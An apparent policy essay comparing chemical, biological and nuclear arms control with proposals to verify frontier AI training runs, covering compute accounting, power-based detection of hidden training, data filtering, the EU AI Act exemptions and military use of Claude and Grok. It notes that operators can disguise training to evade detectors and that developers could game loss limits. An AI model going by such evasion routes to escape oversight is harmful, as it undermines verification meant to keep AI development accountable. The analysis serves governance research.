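| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Declaration above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes |
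| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declaration above 200 tonnes for most plants |
| Everything else | Chlorine | No routine declaration, but the general purpose criterion applies |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects a sample of the declared plants. A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The host may then "manage access" by covering equipment and locking away data unrelated to chemical weapons.

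Companies had feared for their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the companies accepted inspection partly because domestic regulators already visited their plants and partly because the companies helped design the procedures. The chemical industry was also mature, so an inspector was unlikely to see much that competitors did not already know.

The convention has succeeded most in destroying weapons that nobody claimed were peaceful. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The convention's record on disguised or hidden weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but the organisation's investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Chlorine is so common that checking stocks could not have prevented this, so the investigators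 had to establish the violation from how the air force used it.

Small quantities are also hard to police under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because an assassin needs only a few grams of nerve agent and a laboratory can hold that much for legitimate research on protection. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

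States also dispute what the permitted purposes cover. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, killing more than 120 hostages. Russia considered this law enforcement. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying such drugs was inconsistent with law enforcement purposes.

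### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test but no inspectors. It bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. Governments exchange some information about their laboratories each year, though many send nothing. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

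The negotiators deliberately left out verification. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections, and inspectors would have needed access to ordinary research and industry around the world. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had few reasons to cheat.

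The assumption was wrong, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing and hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not confirm its suspicions until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

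Governments later tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Biotechnology companies had campaigned against the inspections, and they had more to lose than chemical companies because much of their value lay in new research.

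Quantities are also less informative in biology. Plutonium does not multiply, so an inspector who finds the right amount can be fairly confident that none is missing. But a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial within days or weeks and destroy it before inspectors arrive. The "types and quantities" test would therefore be much less useful to biological inspectors than it is to chemical inspectors.

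### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a general explanation of when states can agree to control a technology with civilian uses. In their view, an agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes other secrets. Two properties of the technology determine how hard it is to do both.

To judge how easily a technology's civilian and military forms can be told apart, the authors look at its physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly the civilian form could be converted into the military one. When the two are hard to tell apart, states need more intrusive monitoring.

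Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The authors judge it by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. High integration makes inspections riskier. An inspector at a reactor learns mostly about reactors, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all.

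| | Niche | Widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreement possible with little or restricted inspection. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspection or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. A "dead zone" where agreement usually fails. |

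Long-range rockets provide some of the best evidence, because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better satellites also helped, but American analysts emphasised the growing differences between the rockets.

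Early satellites, by contrast, had few uses, and in 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle.

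The theory works less well for chemistry and biology. Modern biotechnology and chemical technology get the same scores: hard to distinguish, niche in the armed forces and widespread in the economy. Yet chemistry is classed with the technologies that states can control and biology is placed in the dead zone, because commercial secrecy turned out to matter more in the biological talks. That is a reasonable account of the history, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the scores alone.

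The dead zone also rests on few real tests. Nobody has seriously tried to ban the pickup trucks that militias arm with machine guns, yet the paper counts the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for its theory. It counts the Biological Weapons Convention, the only treaty in the zone, as moderate support because states could not verify compliance. The zone's five cases are enough to show that such technologies are difficult to control, but not that control is impossible. The paper predicts that artificial intelligence will fall into the same zone.

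The paper does not discuss peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). Its nuclear case defines civilian use as controlled fission, which in practice means reactors and the plants that supply them. (It also attributes the plutonium in India's 1974 test to a fast breeder reactor, but the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor.) By the paper's criteria, though, PNEs clearly belong with the technologies that have few uses and are hard to tell apart from their military counterparts. For these, the theory predicts a narrow agreement with intrusive inspection, which describes the 1976 PNE Treaty well.

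The theory does not predict what happened in 1996, when states gave up PNEs altogether. Nuclear power has the same scores as PNEs, but no government proposed banning reactors to stop the spread of bombs, because many countries wanted the electricity. The theory assumes that states want to keep a technology's civilian use, and is about how closely they must monitor it. If the civilian use is worth little, as with PNEs, states can ban it and avoid having to monitor it.

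### When each kind of rule has worked

Purpose-based rules have worked best when inspectors could check something physical instead of judging intent, such as how much plutonium is in a store or whether a factory's purchases match its sales. This requires a material that people cannot easily copy and a legitimate use that accounts for a predictable amount of it. Other governments must also have enough time to act after the material is diverted and before it causes harm. Owners must be willing to let inspectors in, which was easier for reactor operators and chemical companies than for biotechnology firms.

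Without inspectors, a purpose test mainly restrains governments that do not much want the weapon. It still gives other states legal grounds to complain when evidence emerges, as evidence about Sverdlovsk eventually did.

Rules that ban a technology whatever its purpose have needed less inspection than rules that judge by purpose, but they have required states to give up more civilian uses. States accepted such a ban on nuclear explosions when the civilian use had few supporters and when even a genuine civilian explosion would have given the state that carried it out military knowledge. They also had a reasonable chance of detecting a violation, except at very low yields. Enrichment plants don't meet the first condition, because countries with nuclear power need the fuel they produce.

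The NPT judges nuclear material by its purpose but bans states without nuclear weapons from having nuclear explosives for any purpose, and the first rule depends partly on the second. If these states could build nuclear explosives for mining, a government with 12 kilograms of plutonium missing could say that the plutonium was in a mining device. Because the treaty bans them from having any such device, a government that gave this explanation would be admitting a violation.

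## Whether a frontier training run can be told apart by purpose

Inspectors can police civilian uranium because they can weigh it. A frontier training run is also physical, occupying thousands of chips for weeks and using as much electricity as a town. But a rule based on purpose would work only if runs with a military aim differed from other runs in some way that inspectors could check.

The tests of object, event and knowledge that applied to explosions also apply to AI, with one difference. A nuclear explosion in a gas field was meant to produce gas, and what the engineers learned about the device was a by-product. In AI, the abilities stored in the weights are the intended product. A company that trains a model to find errors in banking software owns weights that could also help someone break into a bank.

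### When a model acquires a purpose

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of text and computer code, much of it from the internet. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Predicting text about chemistry or shipping requires some grasp of those subjects, so pretraining produces broad abilities before the developer needs to decide who will use them.

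The second stage, post-training, turns the result of the first into a usable product. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of this training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

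A customer can add its own stage of training. Alan Hickey, who was working at OpenAI at the time, gives an example in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), the most detailed attempt to apply the idea of distinguishability to large AI models. A model that learns to recognise objects in general during pretraining could then learn from satellite and sensor data to spot an adversary's missiles on the move. Other customers do no training and connect the finished model to their own documents, maps and software.

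The cost of each stage shows how late a purpose can enter. The rule of six FLOP per weight per token gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which the company published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

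Suppose an army then trains the same model further on one billion tokens of its own manuals and reports:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The army used about 0.006 per cent as much compute as the original training. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the original training takes about 69 days and the army's part a little over six minutes. An inspector who watched all 69 days would have seen no military work, because the army's part came afterwards.

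One billion tokens is an illustration, and real post-training can be much larger. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. But developers devote most of that effort to mathematics, programming and other skills that nearly every customer wants, so post-training has not become more specific to one kind of user as it has grown.

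### One model for civilian and military users

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provides the clearest evidence that civilian and military users share models. American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. Anthropic also sells Claude to the public for writing, programming and office work.

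Claude was not the only model used this way. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government, while defending one of Musk's data centres in court, acknowledged using Grok in strikes on Iran. The Pentagon had also awarded several AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, contracts worth up to 200 million dollars. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* reports that Claude had clearance for classified work through Palantir and Amazon.

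Members of the public also found the distinction hard to draw. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the App Store as users boycotted OpenAI over its Pentagon contract. Some of those users had presumably switched to Claude, although its developer, Anthropic, was also a military supplier.

Anthropic tried to control the military's use of Claude by purpose. It refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. He said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but he thought a human had made the final decision, as the company's policy required. The Next Web points out that he could not know whether a human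 had made the decision if he did not know how the models were used. An outside inspector who had seen only the training run would have known even less than Anthropic, which had made the model and written the conditions for its use.

The evidence is incomplete because "Claude" is the name of a family of models, and the military may be running versions that differ from the public ones. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. But developers make this kind of change in post-training, so the difference would probably not show in the most expensive part of the run.

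General training can also produce dangerous abilities that the developer did not specifically seek. Hickey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4, before its safety training, could give details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of these kinds. In April 2026 the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws without having been trained specifically to do so. Anthropic attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

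AI companies have mixed motives for reporting that their models are dangerous, since such reports also make the models look impressive. The report on software flaws is easy to believe, however, because programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to train its models heavily on programming, and the same training would have served a government that wanted a cyber weapon.

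The purpose of a frontier training run is harder to identify than that of a nuclear explosion. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its owner doesn't need to have chosen any of them when training begins. Nuclear explosives had perhaps half a dozen plausible civil uses, and each needed a gas field, a canal route or some other site that inspectors could visit. Critics often object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz (2025) records this objection in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, but argues that the differences can themselves be instructive.

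### Measuring the size of a run

Most monitoring proposals start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The number of chips, their speed and the time available set an upper limit on training compute.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips had done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. It resembles the material balance for plutonium:

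1. The operator keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it used.
2. Inspectors select some of the declared jobs and run parts of them again, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
3. They subtract the confirmed jobs from the total chip-hours available.
4. If too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out on those chips.

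The method checks whether a run exceeded an agreed size. A government could use it to confirm a declaration of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not learn whether the model would serve hospitals or air forces. Even this check is difficult, because rival governments do not yet have a data centre they both trust, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the techniques to need years of development.

Power use offers an independent check on whether chips are training a model or running one. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no such steady rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

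*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings for a whole data centre. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead measured real chips, using built-in sensors that record quantities such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also measured real chips, but with a probe clamped around the power cable, so that an inspector would not have to trust readings from the operator's own equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) used a similar probe, but first recorded what permitted work looked like and then searched for departures from it.

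| Study | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and non-AI work apart |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one chip, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples of prohibited training flagged |
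| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

These results are good for a young field, but they come from laboratories and simulations. Kimpson tested one chip running a model with 168 million weights, more than two thousand times smaller than Meta's. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's system fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases, where the operator disguised the work. The system also had a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent in ordinary use. At a data centre with 100,000 chips all doing permitted work, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms in a single round of checks, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

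All four studies classify computation by type, such as training or inference, and none has a category for "civilian" or "military" use. Better sensors are unlikely to add those categories, because chips perform the same multiplications on X-rays of lungs as on photographs of airfields. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their meter detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can also trigger it. In their simulation, fine-tuning has a somewhat slower rhythm than other training, which might help an inspector identify the stage of training but not what the model is learning.

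*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge. It also notes that developers increasingly improve a model's results by giving it more compute at the time of use. Military use of a finished model is itself inference, and a request to rank targets would look much like a request to rank job applicants on a power meter.

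### Looking for purpose in data, code and people

To learn what a run was for, an inspector would have to look at its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest scheme for doing so, using six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. Inspectors would use this evidence to establish which models, data and code an operator had really used, and could then run agreed tests on them.

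Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that such a system might support, but they point out that somebody must first turn the policy into a technical rule. A cap on the number of operations is already a technical rule, whereas a ban on military use would require somebody to decide which data, code or test results count as military.

Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Pretraining fits that description, but the army in the earlier example could finish its further training in about 17 hours on 100 chips. A system built to monitor the largest projects could therefore miss further training, where purpose is most visible, even though it would cover pretraining, where purpose is least visible.

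Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, looks more closely at the contents of a project. He lists 28 measures, including resident auditors, records that inspectors can request, reviews of training data, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only apparent violations. Some are not ready for use. He designed the measures to find prohibited research methods, which an inspector could recognise whatever their purpose. Inspectors could adapt several of the measures to look for signs of a military project, such as a data set of tank photographs or a program that scores bombing plans.

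Training data would probably be the best physical evidence of purpose, but as Hickey explains, its value depends on the stage of training. Pretraining data is vast and general, so a list of its sources would look similar for most developers. Fine-tuning data is smaller and more specific, so an inspector could learn more from it about whoever chose it. Thousands of labelled radar images of warships, for example, would suggest a military purpose.

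An inspector who found only ordinary text and code in the training data could not conclude that the model was civilian, because the owner might add military data later or connect the model to a military system without further training. Training data records can reveal a military purpose, but an exemption for civilian training would require ruling one out, which the records cannot do.

People involved in a project are the other good source, since they know things about its aims that instruments can't record. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Even honest insiders can disagree about purpose, as de Klerk and Stumpf did over South Africa's nuclear programme.

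Inspectors could also test the finished model, but this would reveal its abilities, not its owner's plans. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare this with a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked similar from the outside, but only one was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which were arranged differently. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on all sides would accept. Research into the inner workings of models may one day supply one for certain abilities, but it is unlikely to supply one for purpose, because a hospital and an air force can use the same weights.

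### What closer inspection would give away

The information that would reveal a training run's purpose is also what governments and companies most want to protect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even to check a run's size, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work.

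Daley worries most that attempts to fix this can make it worse. A government that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's sceptics will then demand more access, and the fear of spying will grow. Better AI analysis adds to the problem, because a foreign agency could draw new conclusions years later from records that had seemed harmless. He therefore wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country can check that they disclose whether it complied and as little else as possible. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

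Filtering is conceivable for a rule about size, because the inspector needs only a number and the secrets are in other information. It is harder for a rule about purpose. To show that a cluster did no military work, the host has to account for all the work it did, and if military and civilian work share the cluster, a truthful account would disclose the military programme. Rahman and Tajdari rightly present it as an advantage that their sensors never access a model's weights or data, but this also means nobody can use those sensors to learn the model's purpose.

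Training compute could serve the same role as yield in the 1976 PNE Treaty, as a quantity inspectors may measure without looking inside the device. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb's yield is closely tied to the damage it can do, whereas Daley calls training compute only a warning indicator. More efficient methods can produce a stronger model from the same compute, and a finished model can gain abilities when it is run with more compute.

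Uranium safeguards depend on a delay between diversion and harm, which AI may not allow. Daley observes that detecting a prohibited run after the owner has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If a civilian model is switched to military use, the delay might be only minutes, or there might be none if the model needs no further training.

### Where purpose does show

Some specialised military AI systems are easier to classify than the largest general models. Hickey gives the example of the models that guide military drones. They need to handle movement and space, respond without delay and fit on a small onboard computer, so they differ from an office assistant that runs in a distant data centre. An inspector shown such a model and its training data could often say what it was for. Hickey rates military hardware as highly distinguishable because outsiders can observe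 its type, its tests and where armies deploy it.

This is an exception to the claim that military and civilian AI look alike, but it applies mostly to systems far smaller than a frontier model. Hickey expects that even when militaries adopt general models in the field, they will often use older, sturdier chips. The largest runs produce the most general models, so runs closer to the frontier are harder to classify by purpose.

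Specialised biological models are an intermediate case. An inspector could easily recognise a model trained on DNA sequences or drug molecules, but could not tell from this what the model was for. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes a drug-discovery model that took six hours to suggest 40,000 possible toxic agents, all untested. The model had been a medical tool until its owners used it to look for toxic agents, and its original training would have given an inspector no sign of that change.

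Training data has sometimes plainly revealed a military aim. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for intelligence work, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Anyone who saw those records would have understood the project's purpose. But the Chinese researchers held the records, and an inspector at Meta's data centre would have found only a general model whose licence prohibited military use.

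Developers can also make a model less useful for causing a particular harm by removing dangerous material before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those subjects and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also largely withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. In a smaller experiment that year, Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced a model's advantage over random guessing by a third on a test of such knowledge.

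Data filtering is the best evidence that pretraining can differ according to how a model will later be used. A model trained on filtered data may lack the knowledge a bioterrorist would want from it, whereas Livermore's low-fission excavation devices were still bombs. Inspectors could review the filter and the data, then test the model to see whether the filter had worked.

The experiments used three hundred million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data, so they do not show that the gap would survive a larger effort. The models could also still use dangerous information that someone included in a prompt. Finally, filtering requires separating harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. That seems feasible for details of dangerous viruses, which few customers need, but much less feasible for programming or planning, which nearly all customers need.

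Filtering training data separates models by hazard, not by purpose. An army could plan air strikes with a model trained without virology material, while a medical laboratory might need the material that was removed. A rule requiring developers to filter out certain material could apply equally to the army's model and the laboratory's, and inspectors would not need to ask what either model was for.

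Hickey's answer is to make civilian and military systems more different than they are now. He assesses the technology part by part:

| Part of the technology | How easily outsiders can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low |
| Data | Low |
| Compute | Low to medium |
| Software built around the model | Medium |
| Hardware that the model controls | High |

He proposes that governments agree on red lines for military competition, share information, check compliance with satellites and other sensors, and limit the weapons that AI may control. He also suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test one another's models, much as an earlier treaty let them fly over one another's territory. If developers built military models with narrow functions, outsiders could recognise them more easily.

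The proposal has an economic problem, because these models are valuable for their generality. An army that can buy a good general model has little reason to accept a narrower one to reassure its rivals. Hickey recognises this and concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more viable than limits on the models. He also wrote in 2024 that military use of large models was still very limited, which made separation look easier than it did two years later.

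Limits on weapons would let inspectors look where the differences are greatest, at a drone or a missile launcher and the software that controls it. They would not need to know how the model inside was trained. But such limits would not necessarily cover a system like Maven, which helps officers choose and rank targets for existing weapons.

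## Whether AI rules should ignore purpose

The main AI laws and international agreements regulate civilian systems and leave out most military ones. This reverses the nuclear case, in which governments set out to stop weapon tests and argued over whether to exempt civilian explosions. The history of peaceful nuclear explosions is useful for AI rules only if the reasons against exempting civilian explosions also count against exempting military AI.

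### Exemptions in the law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. Its *Article 2* excludes AI systems that governments or companies sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left this exclusion unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

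Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law already governs military conduct. Both reasons are about who has authority over armies, not whether military AI is safer than civilian AI or whether anyone can recognise it.

The boundary has already caused disagreement. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. In *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*, published by Tech Policy Press, the Vilnius political scientist Justinas Lingevičius objects that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both exempt and ordinary uses. Article 2 does not, but the recital explains that a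 system sold for both purposes falls under the Act.

The European Commission's official summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military purposes, but under the Act the exemption depends on how people sell or use a system. A targeting system that an army builds on Claude could therefore be exempt, even though nobody designed Claude exclusively for war.

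General-purpose models have their own chapter, with a test that ignores purpose. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official consolidated text, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. However, the Act covers only models that someone places on the EU market, and it leaves out research, testing and development before that point. A training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of Meta's in 2024, could therefore have three different outcomes:

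- If a company sells the model to the public and to an army, the developer has all the duties, although the army's own targeting system is exempt.
- If a defence ministry trains the model and keeps it, nobody has any duties, because the model never reaches the market.
- If a contractor trains it for one ministry, the answer is unclear. Supplying a single customer may count as placing a model on the market, but the ministry could reply that the Act does not affect national powers over security.

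An army that adds its own training to a purchased model is also unlikely to take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The army in the earlier example used 0.006 per cent of the original amount.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025 to assess AI's risks and benefits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

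| Rule | Compute threshold | Treatment of military and security work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Excludes systems sold or used only for these purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | None | Leaves out national defence; parties need not apply it to national security |
| UN scientific panel | None | Mandate limited to non-military AI |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ FLOP | No general exemption, but "lawful activity of the federal government" does not count as a catastrophic risk |
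| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ FLOP | No general exemption |

The two American laws come closest to ignoring purpose. A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon has the same basic duties as one that sells only to banks. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the government could presumably negotiate secrecy terms that override the duty to publish. A state also cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so neither law would cover a model that a federal agency trained itself.

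### Two proposals that ignore purpose

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by size:

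- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10²² FLOP, training is free.

Meta's 2024 model used about 38 times the upper limit. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

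The limits on training depend on the number of operations, regardless of who performs them or why. But the plan makes exceptions for "safe, application-specific AI activities" such as self-driving cars. These exceptions depend mostly on how broad a system's abilities are, which inspectors could test, but the word "safe" is open to dispute. For example, a narrow model that guides missiles is application-specific, but governments might well disagree about whether it is safe.

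OpenAI made a looser proposal on 30 November 2026. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

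loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers would therefore agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could, for example, monitor what their models were doing.

A model's perplexity, like the yield of a nuclear explosion, does not depend on who will use the technology. But a seismologist can estimate yield from another country, whereas finding perplexity requires running the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. The Canadian education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no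 limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers could game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first drawback is serious, since reinforcement learning can take about as much compute as pretraining.

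The proposal is also an agreement among companies, so it would not bind a government that trained its own model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* counts stronger national security among the benefits of AI and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. If only companies observed the limit, governments would have a reason to do the largest training runs themselves.

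### The argument from peaceful nuclear explosions

The case against the PNE exemption can be generalised into an argument with five premises:

1. The activity, in at least one of its forms, is dangerous enough to justify a rule.
2. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether someone is doing it for the regulated purpose or the exempt one.
3. When someone does it for the exempt purpose, it still creates the danger that the rule is meant to control.
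4. Inspectors can enforce a rule that ignores purpose.
5. Ending the exemption costs less than the danger it leaves in place.

If all five are true, the rule should apply whatever the purpose. By 1996 most governments accepted that all five were true of nuclear explosions. This conclusion concerns only how widely the rule applies, not how strict it is. The test-ban treaty banned PNEs outright because governments had already decided to do the same for weapon tests. If they had kept the old limit of 150 kilotons for weapon tests, equal treatment would have meant the same limit for PNEs, as it did in 1976.

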